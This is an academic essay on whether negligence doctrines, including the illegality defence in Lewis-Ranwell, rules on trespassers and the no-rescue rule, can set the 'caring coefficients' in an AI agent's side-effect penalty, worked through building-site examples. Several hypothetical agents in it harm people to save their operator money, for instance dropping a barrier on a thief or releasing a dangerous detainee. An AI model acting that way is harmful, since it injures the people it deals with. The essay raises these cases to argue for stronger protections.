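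Three psychiatrists told the criminal court that he had probably not understood that the killings were wrong. Before acquitting him on the ground of insanity, the jury sent the judge a note asking whether someone would address the failings in his care. The judge ordered his detention in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital.

Lewis-Ranwell then sued the chief constable, the company that provided medical services in police custody, an NHS trust and the county council. He argued that with proper care he would have gone into hospital before the killings and probably come out within about six months. He claimed damages for psychiatric injury, loss of liberty and reputation, the cost of care, and lost earnings for the rest of his life. He also wanted the defendants to pay anything he might owe his victims' families. All the defendants except the chief constable asked the court to dismiss the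 negligence claim before trial, so the judges had to assume that his allegations were true.

#### Why the Court of Appeal allowed the claim

The trial judge refused to dismiss the claim, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. Lord Justice Underhill reasoned that a civil court contradicts the criminal law only if it compensates someone who was criminally responsible. Lewis-Ranwell was not criminally responsible, and his detention was not a punishment. Underhill accepted that people might at first recoil from paying a man who had killed three strangers, but he thought humane and fair-minded people would see that Lewis-Ranwell was a victim too. Such claims were also too rare to affect the health service's budget much.

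Lady Justice Andrews dissented. Insanity is no defence to a civil claim for battery, so Lewis-Ranwell was still liable to the victims' families. She thought it incoherent to hold him liable for the killings and then let him recover the damages from somebody else.

#### How the Supreme Court decided it

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It first asked whether his conduct was the kind that can trigger the defence, since it would be unjust if every trivial illegality barred a claim. The court held that the conduct must engage the public interest, which a purely private wrong such as a breach of contract does not, but that the claimant need not be criminally responsible for it. Killing three people without lawful justification met this requirement.

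The claim failed despite the insanity verdict. Courts had already refused damages to killers whose mental illness had reduced their crime from murder to manslaughter, and the court thought his illness differed from theirs only in degree. The criminal law needs a sharp line between the sane and the insane, but the court saw no reason for civil judges to adopt that line, which many people criticise as out of date. The verdict also confirmed that he had killed the men, and the evidence was that he had intended to.

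Turning to *Patel*, the court identified the law's purpose as protecting life. It conceded that the prospect of losing a civil claim might not deter someone who was insane, but thought a clear rule that unlawful killing never pays might have some deterrent effect. It relied much more on five inconsistencies that it thought the claim would create:

1. One court would order his detention to protect the public, and another would pay him for being detained.
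2. He would be liable to the victims' families for the killings while recovering damages for their consequences.
3. He could sue the defendants, while the victims' families probably could not, because the defendants probably owed the victims no duty of care.
4. He could make the defendants pay what he owed the families, which would shift responsibility for his own acts to them.
5. If a patient killed the careless psychiatrist who had discharged him, the psychiatrist's estate might have to compensate the patient for his detention.

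On the second consideration, the court saw some force in the argument that such claims expose poor care and encourage better care, but it thought inquests and public inquiries did this better. It also found it proportionate to refuse the claim, because the killings were extremely serious and every loss he claimed resulted from them.

#### Was the decision right?

In *Acquitted but Denied*, Laleng argues that the court used "public interest" in two senses without saying so. At the threshold it means the state's interest in condemning certain conduct, and in the *Patel* analysis it means keeping the law coherent. Laleng also objects to treating insanity as a matter of degree, because a person with very little criminal responsibility still has some, whereas Lewis-Ranwell had none. The threshold is also vague. The court relied on the criminal proceedings and the hospital order, so it is unclear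 what would happen if nobody had prosecuted.

Laleng calls the *Patel* analysis circular. The three considerations are supposed to help a judge decide whether a claim would make the law inconsistent. But the Supreme Court treated inconsistency as part of the first consideration, found five examples of it, and gave the other two considerations little role in the decision.

This criticism is convincing, and the first inconsistency on the court's list has a further weakness. In *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), Lord Rodger thought that a careless defendant who caused a patient's mental illness should pay for earnings lost while the patient is lawfully detained under ordinary mental health powers. Compensating someone for lawful detention can therefore be consistent with ordering it. Any inconsistency here must come from the killings, so the question is again whether a man who did not know he was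 doing wrong should bear their consequences.

The court was more justified in refusing to make the defendants pay what he owed the families. Making them pay would have let him shift the cost of the killings to organisations that the families probably could not sue.

American courts disagree about whether to bar such claims. In a case described by the New York Appellate Digest, a criminal court had accepted that the plaintiff was not responsible because of mental disease. An appeal court refused to apply *Barker* to him, reasoning that his illegal conduct had not been knowing or wilful. A Michigan court barred a similar claim, while courts in Illinois and Georgia declined to.

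### Excluding losses instead of people

The defence excludes only losses that are closely enough connected with a particular wrong, so the wrongdoer keeps the law's protection against other losses. *Gray* is the clearest example. The claimant developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a rail crash caused by the defendants' negligence, and while suffering from it he stabbed a pedestrian to death. The defendants did not raise the defence against losses he had suffered before the killing, but the House of Lords refused him damages for later losses under two rules. The narrower rule excludes losses caused by a criminal sentence, and the wider one excludes losses caused by the crime itself.

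Other courts have divided claims in the same way. In a 2022 Scottish case, a man said that a hospital had carelessly discharged him while he was ill and that he had then committed assaults. The judge struck out the losses resulting from his crimes and let the rest of the claim go to trial. In Ontario the same year, five patients whom juries had acquitted of murder because of insanity sued over ill-treatment at a secure hospital. The appeal court used the defence only to exclude income lost while they were detained.

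*Lewis-Ranwell* fits this pattern even though the claimant lost under every heading, because the court traced every heading to the killings. Madan, in *G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others v Lewis‑Ranwell [2026] UKSC 2*, suggests that a claim for a loss with a separate, lawful cause might survive. The claimant's human rights claims and his claim against the chief constable were not part of the appeal. If a nurse now carelessly gave him the wrong drug, nothing in the judgment would stop him from suing over the injury.

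*Barker* is a more serious test because the New York court denied recovery for a bodily injury. But the boy lost only his claim for that explosion. If a careless driver had hit him on his way home, the driver could not have used the bomb as a defence. The explosion was the danger that the boy's crime created, whereas Revill's wound came from another person's unreasonable response to a burglary. That difference explains why Revill could recover damages and the boy could not, though Canadian courts would probably have let both recover something.

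### Refusing damages afterwards

In most of these cases, the defence also leaves the original duty in place and matters only once an injured person claims compensation. The Supreme Court decided *Lewis-Ranwell* on the assumption that the staff had been negligent, and it did not suggest that they could skip assessing later patients.

According to the UBC Wiki, Canada's Supreme Court has held that a plaintiff's illegal conduct does not prevent a duty of care from arising and has treated illegality as a separate defence. That approach is more precise, because a court that finds no duty must reject the whole claim, including losses unrelated to the crime.

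### When crime removes the duty itself

Australian law takes the other approach when people commit certain crimes together. In May 1998, 16-year-old Danelle Miller missed the last train home in Perth and had no money for a taxi, so she stole a car. Her mother's cousin, Maurin Miller, took over the driving, with nine passengers in the car. He drove sensibly at first but then began to speed and go through red lights. Danelle asked him twice to let her out, and he refused. The car hit a pole, killing one passenger and leaving Danelle tetraplegic.

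In *Miller v Miller* (2011), the High Court of Australia held that the driver of a stolen car had owed his passenger no duty of care at the start of the journey. The court began with the purpose of the statute that made using the car a crime. Parliament wanted to protect owners' property, but it also knew that people in stolen cars often drive dangerously. Under Western Australian law, people who plan a crime together also share responsibility for further crimes that are a probable consequence of it. A passenger who joined in the theft could therefore be guilty of the dangerous driving that injured her. The court thought it incongruous to let her sue the driver for the same driving.

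Breaking a law does not always bar a claim for negligence. In an Australian case from 1938, a man leaned out of a tram in breach of a by-law, hit a pole and died. His parents could still sue, because the by-law was not meant to take away a careless passenger's claim.

Danelle Miller won in the end because the majority held that she had left the criminal enterprise when she asked to get out, and that the driver owed her reasonable care from then on. The two sides had already agreed to halve her damages. Justice Heydon dissented because he was not satisfied that asking to get out was enough. In a later Queensland case, a 14-year-old with catastrophic injuries recovered nothing from the driver of a car they had stolen together. Hall & Wilcox's *No compensation for catastrophic injuries suffered by 14 year old criminal accomplice* explains that a passenger who wants to withdraw must tell the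 others in time and do what he reasonably can to undo his part in the crime.

Courts have also denied a duty in cases like Lewis-Ranwell's. A New South Wales court in 2005 and a New Zealand court in 2006 ruled against patients who had killed someone after leaving hospital, holding that the hospital's duty did not extend that far.

The High Court's reasoning explains why Danelle Miller might have had no claim, but it does not mean the driver could ignore her safety. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving causing death, and he still owed care to other road users, who would have been safer if he had slowed down. Owing no duty to his accomplices therefore affected who could sue him but hardly changed how he should have driven.

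An agent may have no such second set of rules. Suppose thieves take a self-driving car whose penalty gives accomplices a coefficient of 0. On an empty road at night, the penalty would not make the car slow down for a bend, even with a 16-year-old accomplice in the back. If she asked to get out, her protection would return only if the car detected her request and interpreted it correctly. A designer should therefore not copy the Australian rule.

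### What a penalty should leave out

A better translation follows Evans's distinction between the fruits of a crime and an injury. The designer keeps the wrongdoer's caring coefficient at 1 but removes two kinds of loss from the total. One is the loss of whatever the person gained by the wrong, and the other is lawful punishment for it. The penalty for harm to a wrongdoer i is then

αᵢ × (Lᵢ − Gᵢ − Sᵢ),

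where Lᵢ is the person's total expected loss, Gᵢ is the part that consists of gains from the wrong, and Sᵢ is the part that consists of lawful punishment.

Suppose a thief is driving out of the building site with cable worth 300 units, and will get away if the agent does nothing. The agent could lock the outer gate and call the police, which would save the cable but cost 20 units for a guard. It could also save the cable by dropping a steel barrier on the moving van, which has a 10% chance of crushing the thief, a loss of 5,000 units. Whether the agent uses the gate or the barrier, the thief loses the cable, worth 300 units to him, and receives a prison sentence he would count as a loss of 400.

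| What the penalty counts | Let him go | Lock the gate and call the police | Drop the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the thief's losses | 0 | −420 | −900 |
| None of his losses | 0 | 280 | 300 |
| Only his injury | 0 | 280 | −200 |

Only an agent that counts the thief's injury as harm, but not the loss of his loot or his freedom, calls the police. An agent that counts all his losses lets him leave, and one that counts none of them drops the barrier to save the cost of a guard.

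Copying comparative fault into the penalty would be a mistake, because a rule meant for dividing damages after an injury could lead the agent to cause one. If the designer multiplied the thief's injury by one-third, as the judge did with Revill's, the expected loss from the barrier would fall from 500 to about 167 units and the score for dropping it would rise to about 133. The agent would still prefer to call the police. But if the outer gate was broken and the barrier was the only way to stop the van, the agent would drop it, whereas an agent that counted the injury in full would let the thief go.

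The agent must also allow for the chance that it has misjudged the situation. If there is a 25% chance that the driver is a worker moving the cable with permission, the agent should count a quarter of the harm that a false accusation would do to that worker. The exclusion for punishment covers only what a court may lawfully impose, so a beating from the guard would still count in full.

This translation protects people more than New York's rule does. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to pack gunpowder into a pipe, a penalty based on *Barker* would ignore the risk to his hands. The New York court was deciding whether to help someone who had already built a bomb, and its reasons for refusing do not apply to a chatbot that can still prevent the injury.

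A hospital trust could make a similar mistake after *Lewis-Ranwell*. Suppose an agent decides which people in police custody receive a mental health assessment, and its penalty counts only losses that someone could recover from the trust in negligence. The penalty would exclude the patient's losses from any killing because of the illegality defence, and probably the victims' deaths because the trust owed them no duty. The agent could then save the cost of the assessment and release a dangerous man with no penalty for the killings that followed.

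## The doctrines combined in one worked case

All of these doctrines bear on whether the agent should switch off the floodlights on the building site at night. A designer could combine them in a single penalty. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published method.

### The combined penalty

The agent gives each permitted action a the score

r(a) − Σᵢ αᵢ × Lᵢ(a),

where party i's expected loss is

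Lᵢ(a) = Σₖ max(bᵢₖ − Vᵢₖ(a), 0).

Here r(a) is what the action saves or earns for the operator, and αᵢ is party i's caring coefficient. Vᵢₖ(a) is party i's expected welfare in interest k (bodily safety, for instance) after the action, and bᵢₖ is the baseline for that interest. The sum over i covers everyone the action might foreseeably harm, and the sum over k covers only protected interests. The permitted actions exclude anything intended to injure a person, no matter how much it would save.

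The parties come from the law on foreseeable plaintiffs, the interests from the rules on kinds of loss, and the baseline from the law on omissions and special relationships. The coefficients and the ban come from the law on trespassers. Following the illegality defence, a thief's losing the loot or being lawfully punished does not count as a loss.

### Switching off the lights

Switching off the lights saves 10 units. A human manager would have left them on until morning, so the baseline is a lit site. A fall into the trench is a loss of 500 units. In the dark, the night worker has a 1% chance of falling, which is an expected loss of 5. For the children known to cross the site, the chance is 0.4% and the expected loss is 2. For a thief, who does not know where the trench is, the chance is 2% and the expected loss is 10. The saving would also let the operator underbid a rival firm for its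 next job, which is an expected loss of 8 to the rival.

| What the penalty counts | Penalty for switching off | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone and every loss | 5 + 2 + 10 + 8 = 25 | On |
| Everyone, but not the rival's lost profit | 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 | On |
| Only the worker and the children | 5 + 2 = 7 | Off |
| The worker, the children and the thief at 0.2 | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 | Off |
| The worker, the children and the thief at 0.4 | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | On |

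Foreseeability alone would include the rival's loss, but the rules on kinds of loss rightly exclude it. If the lights cost only 7 units to run, an agent that counted the rival's loss of 8 would light an empty site to stop its operator from becoming cheaper.

With the rival excluded, the result depends on the thief's coefficient, α. The choice changes at α = 0.3, where 7 + 10α = 10. At that value, the operator will give up as many as 3 units to spare the thief an expected loss of 10. Alamdari and colleagues use a related formula that rewards an agent for leaving others able to act, and they similarly describe its coefficient as a budget for how much reward the agent will give up.

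### How far the turning point moves

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive or HSE, expects companies to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis, especially when they use it to argue against a precaution. Doing so here moves the turning point a long way:

| What changes | Thief's coefficient at which the choice turns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| The thief's chance of falling is 1% | 0.6 |
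| The thief's chance of falling is 3% | 0.2 |
| The lights cost 8 units to run | 0.1 |
| The lights cost 12 units to run | 0.5 |
| The worker has gone home | 0.8 |

A designer who chose 0.4 would protect the thief in the original case. After the worker left, the penalty would fall to 2 + 4 = 6 and would no longer protect the thief, even though the thief would be in just as much danger.

The penalty also multiplies the coefficient by the forecast, so halving the thief's estimated chance of falling has the same effect as halving his coefficient. An operator who wanted the lights off could publish a generous coefficient but use a low forecast. Anyone reviewing the penalty therefore has to check both.

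### A fence wired to injure

Suppose the agent could wire the fence to give intruders a crippling shock. This would save 40 units a night in stolen cable and guards' wages, and would cause the thief an expected loss of 10. Even with a coefficient of 1, wiring the fence scores 30, and the agent would reject it only if the coefficient were above 4. The ban rules it out before the agent calculates a score.

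This is one of the few points on which the law hardly varies. The House of Lords took a harsh view of trespassers in *Addie*, but even there Viscount Dunedin said that an occupier may not set a spring gun. He reasoned that setting one was "just to arrange to shoot him without personally firing the shot", in a passage that the England and Wales Court of Appeal quoted in *Revill*.

The open trench could become a trap too. Suppose thieves who fall into it never come back, which is worth another 4 units a night to the operator. If the agent adds this to the 10 units of electricity it saves, darkness is worth 14 units and the turning point rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The designer should leave the extra 4 units out of r(a), because the operator gains them only if somebody gets hurt. The 10 units can stay in, since the operator saves them even if nobody falls.

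A designer could also reward the agent for harming the thief by giving him a negative coefficient. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could use caring coefficients to make others worse off on purpose. At −0.2, the thief's expected loss would add 2 units to the agent's score, so no coefficient should be below zero.

### The thief in view of a camera

Now suppose the thief is lying hurt where a camera can see him. The burden of calling for help is 1 unit, and the call prevents an expected loss of 250.

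If he fell because the agent had switched off the lights, he is below his baseline, and the agent calls as long as his coefficient is above 1/250, or 0.004. If he tripped over his own ladder, the penalty for ignoring him is zero under the no-rescue baseline, whatever his coefficient, so the designer has to give him the required level of safety that applies to anyone who is helpless.

A recent American case supports doing this even for trespassers. In October 2013 Okiemute Whiteru, who was drunk, fell backwards over a low wall on a Washington metro platform into a trough for electrical equipment. He fractured his spine and could not move. He would have survived if staff had found him in time, but nobody found his body for four days.

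In *Whiteru v. WMATA* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that a passenger who falls into a closed area becomes a trespasser, even by accident. The transit authority still had to take reasonable steps to help him if it knew, or had facts that gave it reason to believe, that he was there and in trouble. Owners need not keep a lookout for trespassers, so it was not enough that a careful inspection would have revealed him. The court left it to a federal court to decide what the staff had known.

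A penalty should not have that limit, because it would again give the agent a reason not to check its camera. The penalty should apply whether or not the agent has looked. If there is a 2% chance each night that the thief is lying injured, not looking scores −1 even with a coefficient of 0.2, while looking and calling when necessary scores −0.02 on average.

The agent may also see something without being sure what it is. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals cited an example from the Restatement (Second) in which a train driver sees a pile of clothing on the track that might contain a person. The driver must keep the train under control until he is certain that no one is there. With a coefficient of 0.2, calling for help is worthwhile for the site agent once there is more than a 2% chance that a shape on the ground is the injured thief. This assumes that the 1 unit counted against calling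 includes the ambulance crew's time if the shape is a tarpaulin.

### An order without numbers

The law gives the designer the ban and a rough order for the coefficients, in which the worker's is at least as high as the children's and the children's is at least as high as the thief's. Several legal rules fit this order but lead to different results. If status makes no difference, as *Rowland* allows, every coefficient is 1, the penalty is 17 and the lights stay on. Under the older rules, with the children at about 0.2 and the thief at 0, the penalty is 5.4 and the lights go off. The Restatement (Third) requires ordinary care toward the worker and the children but does not specify whether a flagrant trespasser's coefficient should be 0.2 or 0.4.

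The one-third of his damages that the burglar recovered in *Revill* is a poor basis for the coefficient, even though it would bring the penalty to about 10.3, just enough to make the agent keep the lights on. The trial judge chose that fraction partly because Newbery was frightened in the night while Revill had acted at leisure, which has no bearing on how much weight an agent should give to an injury to a burglar's arm.

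British workplace safety law comes closer to a set of coefficients. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling under which a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. As a rule of thumb, one HSE division starts from factors that HSE proposed at the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under those factors, a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

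A factor of 3 would raise the worker's expected loss from 5 to 15, and the lights would stay on whatever the thief's coefficient was. Hand's formula implies a coefficient of 1 for the worker. HSE warns that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and it has no algorithm for deciding. It also doesn't let companies use cost-benefit analysis to undermine established good practice. If builders normally light or cover their trenches, a designer who followed HSE would have the agent do the same without running the calculation.

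Hand himself doubted that such weights could be exact. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), a Second Circuit case about a passenger hurt in a collision, later reversed by the Supreme Court on other grounds, he wrote that the likelihood of injury, its seriousness and the interest sacrificed to avoid it are practically impossible to quantify. Weighing them involves a "choice between incommensurables", which the law leaves to a jury because jurors are most likely to reflect common standards. Unlike a jury, the agent's designer has to write down a coefficient to make that choice.

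Engineers of self-driving cars face the same gap. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that compares possible paths by the risk each one imposes on everybody nearby. In the total, it discounts the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke traffic rules. The discount is at least 0 and less than 1, so everyone's risk still counts. A discount of 0.7 would correspond to the thief's turning point of 0.3.

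Geisslinger and colleagues do not say how large the discount should be for any particular violation. They ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios but left the discount out of their evaluation because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They want road users to agree on the weights, but according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), balancing these risks is still mainly up to the vehicle's designer.

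Their planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only when no other path is available. A limit of 8 units on anyone's expected loss would keep the floodlights on for the thief whatever his coefficient. Such a limit is a useful safeguard against too low a coefficient, but the designer then has to justify setting it at 8 units.

### When one person fits two classes

The children are both foreseeable victims and trespassers. In *Addie*, the four-year-old's death at the colliery was easy to foresee, but his status as a trespasser defeated the claim. Similarly, a high chance of injury makes no difference in the formula if the coefficient is zero.

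How the designer classifies the children can change the result for everyone on the site. With the thief's coefficient at 0.4, the penalty is 11 if the children have a coefficient of 1, but 9.4 if they have the trespasser's 0.2. At 9.4, the lights would go off for the worker as well. The children should have a coefficient of 1. The best argument for a discount is that trespassers can easily protect themselves by staying away, and that argument is weak when the trespasser is a six-year-old who does not understand what a trench is.

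The no-rescue rule and the occupier's duty can also conflict over the baseline. Suppose the previous manager had always switched the lights off at ten. The children would then be no worse off with the agent in charge, so under the no-rescue rule there would be no loss to penalize. But the law on occupiers covers dangers due to things "done or omitted to be done" on the premises, so the owner cannot use always having left the trench dark as a defence. The designer should follow the occupier's duty and give the children a required level of safety, as the worker already has.

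The worker can change class too. Whiteru stopped being a passenger when he fell over the wall, and a worker who climbs a barrier to fetch a dropped phone might become a trespasser in the same way. If the required level applied only in permitted areas, the worker would lose it when it was most likely to matter. It should apply until the worker leaves the site.

The agent will often not know which class someone belongs to. Suppose it sees a figure climbing the fence and, as before, puts the expected loss in the dark at 10 units. The coefficient is 0.2 for a thief and 1 for a child or a returning worker. Let q be the chance that the figure is not a thief. The average coefficient is then q + 0.2 × (1 − q), which exceeds the turning point of 0.3 when q is above 12.5%. The agent should therefore keep the lights on unless it is at least 87.5% sure that the figure is a thief.

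## Whether a liability rule can guide an agent's conduct

Judges developed the duty of care to decide who pays after an injury, but an agent has to choose its actions before one happens. The case for using the law as a template for a side-effect penalty depends on four premises:

1. Courts have worked out whose interests a person must take into account.
2. Courts limited the duty of care for moral reasons.
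3. Those reasons apply to AI agents too.
4. A designer can write the limits into an agent's objective.

The premises can hold for one doctrine and fail for another, so a designer can't accept or reject negligence law as a whole.

### Have courts worked out whose interests count?

Courts still disagree about how to use foreseeability. In *Purging Foreseeability*, Cardi repeats a law teacher's remark that it might as well be called "strawberry shortcake", because judges have stretched the word so far. Even within one state, courts consider foreseeability at different stages of a case. One California appeal court treated it as a question of duty when a passing car killed a tow-truck driver who was removing a drunk driver's car. Another treated it as a question of proximate cause when a drunk driver hit a police officer who was arresting another drunk driver.

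A court also has to decide only the dispute between the parties before it. In *Mussivand v David* (1989), the Supreme Court of Ohio considered whether a man having an affair with a married woman owed her husband a duty not to pass on a sexually transmitted disease. The court found that he did, relying on facts such as his being a doctor and knowing that she was married. It left open whether he would owe a duty to other people she might sleep with, which a designer would need to know.

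The cases are also a skewed sample. People sue over losses that are worth the expense of a lawsuit, so court rulings deal with broken legs much more often than with small losses spread over a whole town.

The premise is much stronger for physical injury. Esper and Keating say duty is not an issue in most injury cases, because everyone already owes everyone else reasonable care. Cardi expected few results to change if foreseeability were removed from duty, since judges would still dismiss hopeless claims by ruling that no reasonable jury could find carelessness or proximate cause. The two California courts disagreed about where foreseeability belongs in a lawsuit. An agent that leaves a broken-down lorry on a motorway doesn't have to settle that question, and should count both the tow-truck driver and the police officer.

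### What a duty is

Whether the limits rest on moral reasons depends partly on what judges are doing when they rule on duty. Cardi quotes the American scholar William Prosser as saying, "There is a duty if the court says there is a duty". If Prosser was right, "duty" is only a label for a decision about liability, and a designer should look instead at the policy behind the decision.

Goldberg and Zipursky (1998), in *The Moral of MacPherson*, replied that a duty is a real obligation that one person owes to another. Cardi explains this view by comparing "duty" with the verb "to injure", which makes no sense unless there is somebody to injure. Weinrib (2001), in *The Passing of Palsgraf?*, likewise defended the older structure Cardozo had set out. He thought the draft Restatement (Third) served judges worse than its predecessor because it lacked suitable categories for thinking about negligence.

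Cardi, like Esper and Keating, starts from a general duty of care and accuses judges of using duty to take cases away from juries. Esper and Keating accept rulings that cover a whole class of cases, such as Colorado's rule that ski-lift operators owe passengers the highest practical degree of care. They object when a judge finds no duty on the particular facts.

One case they discuss shows how such a ruling could mislead a designer. A foul ball permanently injured the eye of a spectator standing near third base at a high school baseball game. The school had put a 24-foot screen behind home plate but only a three-foot fence along the baselines. The New York court ruled for the school and said it was defining the duty that ballpark owners owe to spectators. But it reasoned that a screen behind home plate, where the danger is greatest, was enough. A designer who read this as "no duty to spectators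 near third base" might give them a coefficient of zero in the penalty, although the court never suggested that injuries to their eyes didn't matter.

#### What each view means for the list

If duties run between particular people, a designer would choose the protected parties based on relationships and record why the agent owes something to each class. Under a general duty, the designer would start with everyone and need a reason to remove a class.

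For physical injury, the two lists would contain nearly the same people. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that we ordinarily have a duty to take care not to put others at unreasonable risk of physical harm. The difference appears when the designer forgets somebody. Suppose the agent on the building site is about to have a waste container in the street emptied into a crusher, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is asleep inside. If a death counts as a loss of 30,000 units, the expected loss is 3 units, while looking inside counts as a loss of 0.5. An agent that protects everyone by default looks inside, but one with a list of workers, visitors, neighbours and trespassers may not, because nobody thought of a person sleeping in a container.

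That makes the general duty the safer starting point, even for a designer who finds Goldberg and Zipursky's theory more convincing. Relationships still matter for deciding who is entitled to help. In *Seven Critics* (January 2026), Keating was still defending his theory against the charges that it cannot explain why duties run between particular people or why the law treats harming and failing to help differently.

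### Reasons for courts and reasons for conduct

Despite their differences, Esper and Keating agree with Goldberg and Zipursky that duty concerns how people ought to behave and is more than a device for shielding defendants. Golanski (2012) disagrees with both pairs in *A New Look at Duty in Tort Law*. He argues that a community asks what its members owe each other, but a court asks how it should rule, which includes considering the ruling's effects on society and what courts can do well. He concludes that duty comes mainly from policy.

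Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, reads Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf* as an attempt to make a class of cases more predictable by moving decisions from juries to judges. On that reading, the opinion is weak evidence about whether the guards should have cared about a woman further down the platform.

One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to ask whether a reason would still matter if nobody could sue. In 1985 New York's highest court barred a power company's non-customers from suing over a blackout caused by the company's gross negligence. The court feared that so many claims would ruin the company and endanger the public's electricity supply. That danger would not exist without lawsuits, so it gives an agent running the grid no reason to ignore a non-customer stuck in a lift.

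The same is true of the fear of too many claims. Suppose the site agent plans to test a siren at three in the morning, which would wake 10,000 people and cause each of them £20 of distress. If they all sued and each case cost £5,000 to try, the courts would spend £50 million on claims for £200,000 of harm. A judge has a good reason to refuse such claims, but the agent should still move the test to noon if doing so costs £1,000.

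Courts also have to deal with difficulties of proof, and some liability rules reflect this. Cardi traces the special rules on distress partly to the difficulty of telling whether distress is real and valuing it in money. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This rule could change who wins a lawsuit, but a model should avoid defrauding people whether or not the fraud would be easy to prove.

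California's courts also consider the cost and availability of insurance when deciding whether a duty exists. Insurance affects who should bear a loss but doesn't remove it. If the agent crushes an insured van worth £20,000, somebody is still £20,000 worse off.

Courts also have to worry about hindsight, because juries see only the cases in which somebody got hurt, and a small risk can look obvious afterwards. A judge may use the duty requirement to protect defendants from this bias. The agent doesn't have this problem when it chooses an action, and the test for breach already tries to ignore the result. Cardi imagines two people who drink the same amount and pass out at the wheel. One knocks down a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because each created the same range of risks.

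Sometimes "no duty" only means that a different branch of law applies. Esper and Keating give the example of a defective turbine on a ship. If it damages only itself, the buyer generally has to rely on contract law. If it explodes and injures the buyer, negligence law applies. If it only frightens the buyer, usually no law does. An agent that followed only the negligence rules would ignore the cost of a ruined turbine, even though contract law protects the buyer against it.

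#### Sorting the limits

Most of the limits on duty have reasons of both kinds behind them:

| Limit | Reasons for courts | Reasons for conduct |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to unforeseeable people | It lets judges end weak cases early | People can't guard against dangers they can't see |
| Little protection for financial loss | Liability could be endless, and contract law may apply | People may compete and may turn down a deal |
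| Little protection for distress at another's injury | Proof is hard, and courts want a clear line | Patients may make choices that upset their relatives |
| No general duty to rescue | It is hard to say which bystander should pay | People need room to live their own lives |
| Less care for trespassers | Owners want predictable rules | Precautions cost money, and trespassers can stay away |
| No damages for some wrongdoers | Courts should not contradict each other | Nobody has a right to keep stolen goods |

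A reason for conduct does not automatically justify a lower coefficient. The agent's forecast and score already allow for how hard people are to foresee and what precautions cost, so lowering the coefficient for either reason would count it twice. Neither the forecast nor the cost of precautions includes the freedom to compete or a patient's right to choose, so these reasons can justify excluding certain losses from the penalty, but not excluding certain people from its protection.

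Some legal scholars similarly reserve the word "duty" for rulings about the relationship between the two sides and call the rest immunity from being sued. Cardi thinks this line is too fine for courts to draw in practice. A designer has more reason to try, because a penalty that copied an immunity would ignore an injury for the benefit of a court that won't be involved.

### How an agent differs from the reasonable person

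Judges measure care against an imaginary reasonable person, who has one body, limited attention and other things to do. An AI agent can watch many places at once and may be running thousands of sites.

Running the agent at more sites does not by itself change Hand's comparison, because the burden and the expected loss grow together, but it lets the developer learn more. Suppose the penalty omits a class of passers-by, and this creates a 1 in 50,000 chance of an avoidable injury at each site every night. A human manager who worked 250 nights a year for 30 years would have about a 14% chance of ever seeing such an injury. With 10,000 copies of the agent working every night, one would happen about every five nights, or about 73 times a year.

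A developer that collects reports from many sites can discover a danger that no single manager could be expected to notice. It can also spread the cost of looking. A study costing 20,000 units would not be worth doing for one site, but it comes to 2 units each for 10,000 sites. A court may excuse an ordinary person for failing to think of someone, but that is a poor reason for a developer to leave the overlooked person off the list of people the penalty protects.

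Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. Among 10,000 human managers, some will forget about children, but others will remember them because they have their own. If the agent's penalty leaves children out, every site its copies manage is dangerous to children. Desai and Riedl (2026) add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agents' speed may make their errors more frequent and more costly than people's.

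#### An agent with nothing else to do

The no-rescue rule protects people's freedom to pursue their own commitments, and an agent does not obviously have any. *The Moral of MacPherson* describes the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Utilitarianism holds people as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause, and Williams thought this left too little room for the projects and attachments that make a person's life worthwhile. An agent minding a building site at night has no family or creative work that a duty to rescue would interrupt.

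Its operator does have projects, though, and bought the agent to help with them. If the agent helped strangers whenever they would gain more than the operator lost, it might never finish a delivery. The no-rescue rule therefore still has a purpose, which is to protect the operator's money and plans. That is a weaker reason to ignore an emergency when helping would barely affect either, such as by calling an ambulance.

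#### Law as a minimum for people

The most serious problem with applying these rules to an agent is that courts wrote them for people who already have other reasons to behave well. A swimmer with no legal duty to a drowning stranger may still jump in out of kindness or because he would be ashamed to walk away. The law can safely require little of him because other motives also influence what he does.

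In the gridworld experiments, the penalty was the agent's only reason to consider other people. If it gave harm to a thief a coefficient of 0.2, nothing else in the agent made up the remaining 0.8. Agents built on language models may be different, since their training also encourages honesty and concern for others. But a designer can't assume that this training will cover every case the law leaves out, especially if further training rewards the agent for saving money.

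Software also does not face the financial and even criminal penalties that the law uses to discipline human agents, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*. A person under a vague duty may be cautious because he fears a lawsuit, but an AI agent will be cautious only if its designer gives it a reason to be.

Nearly all of these differences are reasons to require more of an agent than the law requires of a person. The main exception is that an agent acts for somebody else, who should not have to bear the burden of every good deed the agent could do.

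### Can a designer write unsettled law into an objective?

A designer who wants to follow the law first has to choose which law, since the rules on trespassers alone could put the thief's coefficient anywhere from 0 to 1. AI will probably add to the confusion. Abungu expects one judge might call an injury caused by an AI agent foreseeable while another calls the same injury a freak event.

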